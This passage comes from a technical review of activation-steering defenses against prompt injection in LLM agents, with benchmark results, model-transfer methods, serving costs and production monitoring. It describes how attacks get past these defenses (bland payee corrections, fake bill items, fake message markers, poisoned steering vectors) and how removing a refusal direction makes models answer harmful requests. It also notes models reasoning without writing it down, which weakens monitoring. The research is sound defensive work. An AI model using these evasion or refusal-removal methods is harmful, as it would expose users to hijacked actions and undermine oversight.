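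The best layer to edit may also depend on the source. On a template it had not seen, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B classified tool outputs perfectly by layer 4. At that layer it classified memory correctly only 58.6 percent of the time, and it did not reach 95.3 percent until layer 24. The layer where a probe can read the role is a poor guide to where an edit works, but the difference between sources is a reason to repeat the layer sweep for each one.

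CounterSteer transferred much better between environments. Russinovich fitted one vector per model on instructions he had planted in his own records, and the same vector then worked across AgentDojo. On Gemma-4-31B, successful attacks fell from 28 of 49 to 1 in banking and from 13 of 49 to none in Slack. The gpt-oss-20b vector also stopped the replayed email attacks from LLMail-Inject, which was not used to build it.

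His more varied fitting data may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues fitted each AgentDojo direction within a single environment, so their directions may have captured more features specific to that environment. CounterSteer's wider edit may also help. No experiment has separated these explanations. He tested only sources that reached the model as tool results or retrieved documents, so his results don't show whether his vectors would work on stored memory.

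Testing injections from only one source can also make a vulnerable model look as if it hardly needs a repair. Without a defense, Gemma-4-31B obeyed at least 87 percent of the injections in web pages, but only 5 to 11 percent of those in structured tool logs and none of the 96 in ordinary prose.

### The same recipe on a new model

Russinovich used the same recipe on five models and arrived at a different configuration for almost every one. The behavior direction in the table is the difference between followed and resisted injections. Doses are in standard deviations of each model's fitting data, so they can't be compared directly across models.

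| Model | Layers | Dose | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12, 16, 20 | 8.06 | Behavior mixed with user role, 8 to 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8, 20, 32 | 12 | Behavior |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4, 28, 36 | 8 | Behavior |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20, 24, 28 | 17 to 18 | Behavior |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12, 16, 20 | 5 | Behavior |

Layers with the same number aren't necessarily comparable across models either, because models differ in depth. Layers 12 to 20 are in the second half of gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, but around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32.

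Whether a direction works can depend on the model. The user-role direction, for example, steers gpt-oss-20b but not Qwen3-30B. Using this direction rests on a plausible theory that injections work by looking like something the user wrote. Successful injections looked more like user text than failed ones at all 12 layers tested on gpt-oss-20b, but resemblance to user text didn't predict success on Qwen3-30B.

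Even the examples used for fitting may need to change between models. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded more often the more authority they claimed. On GLM-4.5-Air, firm instructions succeeded 57.6 percent of the time, while explicit overrides of earlier instructions succeeded 38.2 percent. On Gemma-4-31B, explicit overrides produced no argument hijacks in 72 attempts. Attacks chosen because they work on one model may therefore rarely succeed on another, leaving few successful examples for fitting a direction.

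Yu and colleagues also had to fit new directions for new models, but the same procedure worked reasonably well on them. A direction fitted on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the success rate of memory attacks from 58.7 to 19.8 percent, and one fitted on Gemma-2-9B lowered that of Slack attacks from 82.5 to 34.0 percent.

The best layer to patch varies even within a family of models. Wen and colleagues found that patching worked best at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (67 percent of the network's depth), layer 28 of 40 in Qwen3-14B (70 percent) and layer 58 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (91 percent). Expecting the best layer to be somewhere late in the network is safer than copying a layer number or percentage from another model.

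### Reasoning, expert routing and agents

Changing how a model runs can affect a repair as much as changing the model. When Wen and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-4B, single-token patches became much weaker, and the best layer for them moved from 24 to 31. In their view, the decision to comply spreads over the reasoning the model writes, so the last token of the prompt no longer controls it. A layer sweep done without reasoning is therefore a poor guide to where to patch the same model with reasoning on.

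On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its parts), the patch barely beat a random vector even at its best layer. The margin was so small that this layer could easily have come out best by chance.

In the agent tests on Mistral-7B, a probe could detect from the first layer whether a tool result contained an attack. Predicting whether the agent would obey the attack was much harder, with AUROCs of 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. Single-token patches failed on these agents both at the last token of the prompt and at the token where the agent begins the attacker's action. The agent had obeyed in only 10 of the 24 AgentDojo cases, so the evidence from AgentDojo is limited.

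CounterSteer's wider edit did protect a close relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons at length. A defender moving to a reasoning model or an agent may therefore need to widen the edit as well as refit it.

### Moving a vector between models

Fitting a new vector requires examples of good and bad behavior from the new model. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by reusing a vector from another model. The simplest way is to copy it unchanged. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tried this with a refusal vector between LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words, and Llama-3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) says earlier work shows that a vector copied without a map between the two models does not transfer.

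They learn a map first:

1. Run the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and save the activations, $x_i$ from the source and $y_i$ from the target.
2. Find the matrix that best turns each $x_i$ into $y_i$.
3. Multiply the source model's refusal direction by this matrix to get a direction for the target.
4. Remove that direction from the target's activations and count how many harmful requests it now answers.

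A flexible matrix might simply construct the target's own refusal direction from the examples. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore also tested a stricter map that can turn or reflect the space but not stretch it:

$$\min_Q \sum_i \|Q x_i - y_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I$$

For example, if the target's activations were the source's rotated by 90 degrees, $Q$ would map a refusal direction of (1, 0) to (0, 1).

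The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered with the flexible map in place. Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba are state-space models, which pass information along in a running memory instead of using attention.

| Source → target | No edit | Target's own direction removed | Moved direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
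| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The moved direction kept at least 61 percent of the effect of the target's own direction, and exceeded it in three cases. The stricter map also worked from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, raising the share of harmful requests answered to 44.0 percent. The result was less clear on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where the moved direction raised the share from 3.0 to 54.7 percent but a random direction also raised it to 32.3 percent.

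These tests are good evidence that different models represent refusal in similar ways, but weaker evidence that a defender can reuse a repair. They show that a direction moved from one model to another can break refusals. The paper's main jailbreak defenses use directions estimated in each model, and using one model's layers and steering strength on another failed. The map also needs the target model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which are the same data a defender would use to compute the target's own direction.

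Moving a direction from one model to another does help with detection, rather than editing, when labeled examples are scarce. With the same few labeled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, a detector moved from Llama caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts in unfamiliar categories, compared with 62.8 percent for a newly fitted one, both at a 5 percent false positive rate.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) trains its maps without refusal data. Its method needs one map in each direction and two forward passes per generated token. It handles the dose separately, comparing the original model's dose with one retuned for the new model over a sixteenfold range.

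Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, need no learned map. They describe a direction by how closely it aligns with a model's activations on 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. If $c$ is this list of 300 numbers, averaged over several source models, and the rows of $A$ are the new model's activations on the same anchors, centered and scaled to length one, then the new direction is

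$$v = A^\top c$$

Suppose there are two anchors, and the source direction aligns fully with the first and not at all with the second, so $c = (1, 0)$. If the new model's activation on the first anchor is $(0, 1)$, then $v$ is also $(0, 1)$.

Steering with these rebuilt directions raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points. The method depends on the models arranging the anchors similarly. Directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.79, but their average cosine with directions from Gemma was only 0.19. Kim and Han also chose the layer to use in each model by how well its directions agreed with the other models' directions. That choice seems to require labeled examples from the new model, although computing $v$ does not.

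These steering results concern refusal, so they don't show whether a map would preserve a direction that removes a backdoor or makes an agent ignore an injected instruction. Transfer may be harder for prompt injection, since vectors for it sometimes fail to carry over between two environments on the same model.

### Untested on the strongest models

The main injection studies cover open-weight models with about 1.5 to 106 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues edited models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues patched models of up to 32 billion. The largest model in the CounterSteer tests was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 106 billion. None of these studies tested an edit on the strongest proprietary models.

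Size alone gives little basis for predicting results on a new model. When Yu and colleagues ran the same synthetic attacks on six undefended models, the success rate was 37.5 percent on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 47.0 percent on the 7B version and 42.5 percent on the 14B version, but only 27.1 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Training and prompt format may matter more than the number of parameters.

One result suggests that edits could stay fairly simple as models grow. Wen and colleagues limited their patch to the eight directions along which activations varied most, and this kept about 90 percent of the full patch's effect on Qwen3 models of 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Patching a single direction was much less effective, flipping 33, 54 and 46 percent of cases respectively. All three models were dense, so the result is only weak evidence about a large mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it acts.

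## Serving a repaired model: access, speed and upkeep

An activation edit has to run inside the model while it processes a request, so only the party that runs the model can install one. The edit adds almost no computation per request. Most of the effort goes into fitting the edit, marking untrusted text correctly and retesting after each change.

### What an operator needs

To run a defense like CounterSteer, an operator needs:

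1. Server code that can change activations at chosen layers.
2. The exact token positions of all untrusted text.
3. A direction, layers and a dose fitted to that particular model.
4. A set of attacks and harmless tasks to run again after every change to the model or its prompt.

An ordinary API exchanges only text. The model's activations stay on the provider's machines, so customers can't read them to fit a direction or change them during a request. Russinovich therefore limits his method to open-weight models. API customers can still filter text, add warnings to the prompt or rerun requests on altered input.

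A provider could install the edit for its customers, but it would need to know which parts of each request came from third parties. The edit would still miss third-party text pasted into the user's message.

Marking untrusted text is simple in principle, because the server builds each prompt from separate messages and can record where each tool result starts and ends. Searching the finished prompt for the markers between messages is riskier, because an email could contain a fake marker that seems to end the tool result early. The edit would then not cover the rest of the email. Attackers already write similar text, as the replayed LLMail-Inject attacks showed.

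Text also loses its mark when the model repeats it. If the model quotes a stranger's instruction in a reply, the quotation becomes part of the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. Russinovich tried to exploit this over two turns. The instruction appeared in the model's first reply in 12 of 18 cases, but the model never adopted the attacker's value in the second turn, even without a defense. The attack was too weak to show whether this gap matters.

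### Running cost and setup cost

On gpt-oss-20b, prefill took a median of 0.181 seconds with CounterSteer and 0.182 seconds without it. The model generated 13.52 tokens a second either way, and peak memory was the same, since the stored vectors take up only about 15 kilobytes. These figures come from 21 attacked episodes whose timings varied widely, so a small slowdown is still possible. The generation speed is low for a model of this size, which suggests a research setup. An operator whose server handles many requests at once would need to measure speed and memory use on that server.

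Other defenses take more resources to run. In He and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard's reruns added 27 seconds per task. AGRI needs no second run, but the advice it inserts can greatly lengthen the context. SecAlign adds no step at run time, but the operator has to store and serve a separate set of weights, which took up 39 gigabytes in Russinovich's version.

Most of the work in using CounterSteer comes before deployment. Running the fitting episodes, saving their activations and computing the direction took about 1 hour for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2.3 hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on one server node. The smaller model took longer, so fitting time evidently depends on more than model size. Evaluation takes longer than fitting. The AgentDojo evaluation of GLM-4.5-Air alone took 12.2 hours, partly because that model had a larger token budget.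 For Llama, Russinovich completed the whole recipe in one day.

The longest fitting time and the GLM evaluation add up to 14.5 hours of setup. At 27 extra seconds per task, AttriGuard's reruns would add that much time over about 1,900 tasks. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and hardware, and a search over several doses would multiply the evaluation time. Still, a busy service would probably recover the setup time quickly, while a small one that often changes models might not.

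An operator could save the fitting time by downloading a vector, but an attacker may have tampered with it. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such an attack in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*. They replaced 4 to 6 percent of the tokens in the texts used to compute vectors for harmless changes of style, and the poisoned vectors raised the success rate of harmful requests by 19 to 51 percentage points compared with clean ones. A poisoned vector still changes the style as advertised, and recomputing it from the published texts doesn't reveal the tampering because the texts themselves are poisoned. Testing the model on harmful requests with the vector switched on is a better check. Removing the vector's refusal component reversed about 82 percent of the increase in the success rate.

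### Retesting after a change

An update can affect the defense even if the model's weights stay the same. Russinovich found two versions of Gemma-4-31B on his machines, with identical weights but different chat templates, the rules that turn messages into a single prompt. He no longer had a record of which version he had used to fit the direction, so he rendered all 576 fitting prompts with both templates. The text and token positions matched exactly, which meant the direction was unaffected. With another model or set of prompts, the positions could have shifted, and the edit would then have missed part of the untrusted text. Operators can avoid this uncertainty by saving the model version, template, direction, layers and dose together.

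Changes to the system prompt also matter. The email assistant in LLMail-Inject had two warnings against following injected instructions, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. When Russinovich removed both from the undefended gpt-oss-20b, the success rate of 256 replayed attacks rose from 7.0 to 25.4 percent. Either warning alone kept the rate close to the original. An operator who deleted one warning might see little effect, then delete the other and let far more attacks succeed. Russinovich did not report how CounterSteer performs without the warnings.

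Gated defenses also need the probe's input in service to be the same kind as its training input. In the AGRI port for gpt-oss-20b, the difference between the replayed prompts and those from the serving software was 0.055, just above Russinovich's limit of 0.05. No gate decision changed in the cases he checked, but a larger mismatch could make the gate miss attacks or raise false alarms.

Retests are also noisy. In repeated runs of the undefended gpt-oss-20b on the same 180 AgentDojo cases, attack success ranged from 43.2 to 48.9 percent, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. A difference of a few points after an update may therefore be noise. Running the old and new versions side by side on the same cases makes a real change easier to see.

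### Edits that stay in the cache

When a model generates text, it doesn't recompute every earlier token. Each attention layer saves two vectors per token in the key-value cache: a key, which later tokens use to decide how much attention to pay to it, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. If an edit changes an activation from $h$ to $h - c\,d$ before it enters such a layer, the saved value is

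$$v' = W_V(h - c\,d) = W_V h - c\,W_V d$$

where $W_V$ is the layer's value matrix (the formula leaves out the rescaling that the layer does first). The shift $-c\,W_V d$ stays in the cache. A later token that gives this token 30 percent of its attention takes in 30 percent of the shift, even if the server edits nothing else. Switching the edit off halfway through a conversation therefore doesn't undo it, because the server would have to recompute the earlier tokens.

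The effect can build up if the server edits every token. Each new token picks up some of the earlier shifts and gets its own edit, and both affect later tokens. *Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for a 2026 paper, calls this KV-cache contamination. In its tests, Qwen2.5-7B's replies became less coherent over successive turns when steering gave the model a persona, but not when a prompt did, so conversation length alone can't explain the decline.

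The proposed fix, Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD), takes its signal from what a system prompt adds to the attention layers' output. It makes smaller changes inside those layers and uses a gate to select which tokens to change. Average coherence drift improved from −18.6 to −1.9, and expression of the intended trait at the tenth turn rose from 78.0 to 93.1 percent.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar decline over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, measured as the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept. The share fell from 36 to 10 percent with a standard method that adds a difference-of-averages vector, because the model got stuck in repetition loops. It fell from 52 to 37 percent with the strongest existing steering method in the comparison. With a system prompt, it fell from 91 to 71 percent, but the replies stayed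 fluent. The paper's own steering method overtook the system prompt by the last turn, so stored edits don't necessarily ruin a long conversation.

Both tests steered a model toward a persona or concept, so they apply only indirectly to hijacking. CounterSteer edits each tool result once and never directly edits the model's replies, which should limit the buildup. Many edited tool results can still accumulate over a long agent session. This could be one reason GLM-4.5-Air lost benign utility on AgentDyn but not on AgentDojo, though AgentDyn's tasks are also harder. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the final task the same and varying the number of harmless tool results before it.

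### Monitors in production

No developer appears to have publicly documented using activation edits to stop hijacking in a production system. Companies don't disclose all their defenses, so undisclosed use is possible. Russinovich works at Microsoft and calls his final settings the "deployed configuration", but his results come from benchmark tests on open-weight models, not from a Microsoft product.

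Developers do use monitors that read a model's activations and can raise an alarm, but these don't change what the model computes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but that its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Such monitors are of interest partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes a model's written reasoning less useful for catching problems.

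The use of monitors in production is only weak evidence that activation edits are ready for production. A developer can send a monitor's alarm to a person or a second check before acting on it, so a false alarm need not affect the user. An edit takes effect immediately, and a bad one can spoil a legitimate task without anyone noticing.

### What other controls have to cover

Even a well-maintained edit misses some attacks, especially argument hijacks. In Russinovich's held-out tests, argument hijacks were 10 of the 11 attacks that got past CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b and 13 of the 16 on Qwen3-30B. Injected text can also end up in a legitimate call that the attacker didn't target. In the tool-log tests, an automatic check flagged this in 21.2 percent of defended runs on gpt-oss-20b and 30.0 percent on Qwen3-30B. It also flagged 12.5 and 13.3 percent of runs with no attack, so the real rates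 are lower. Russinovich doesn't count these cases as successful attacks, but they could matter if the text goes into an outgoing email or a customer record.

A provenance check can address both problems by tracing where a tool argument came from. Russinovich suggests combining CounterSteer with ROPE, which accepts a value in a protected argument only if it came from the user or from a source the user named. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a particular email, and a stranger's email supplies a different account number, ROPE should reject that number even if the model has accepted it. The check doesn't depend on how the stranger worded the email, so it could stop the bland corrections that often get past CounterSteer. However, the operator has to track each value's origin through the whole task.

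Provenance helps less if the attacker can alter the source the user named. In the banking tests with AutoDojo, the most successful attack added a fake item to a bill the user had asked the agent to pay, so the item came from an approved source. Stopping it would require checking whether the payment is plausible. The table lists suggested controls for this and other gaps.

| Attack | Why CounterSteer can miss it | Possible control |
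|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email changes the payee | A bland correction barely registers as an instruction | Check where the account number came from |
| Someone adds a step to a to-do list the user told the agent to follow | The user's request gives the model another reason to obey | Limit which actions the list can authorize |
| Someone adds a fake item to a bill the user named | The item contains no instruction | Compare it with known payees or ask the user |
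| A tool's description contains an instruction | CounterSteer edits only tool results | Review the description before the agent can use the tool |

Russinovich did not test CounterSteer together with ROPE, so it is unclear how many attacks would get past both, or how many legitimate tool calls the provenance check would block.
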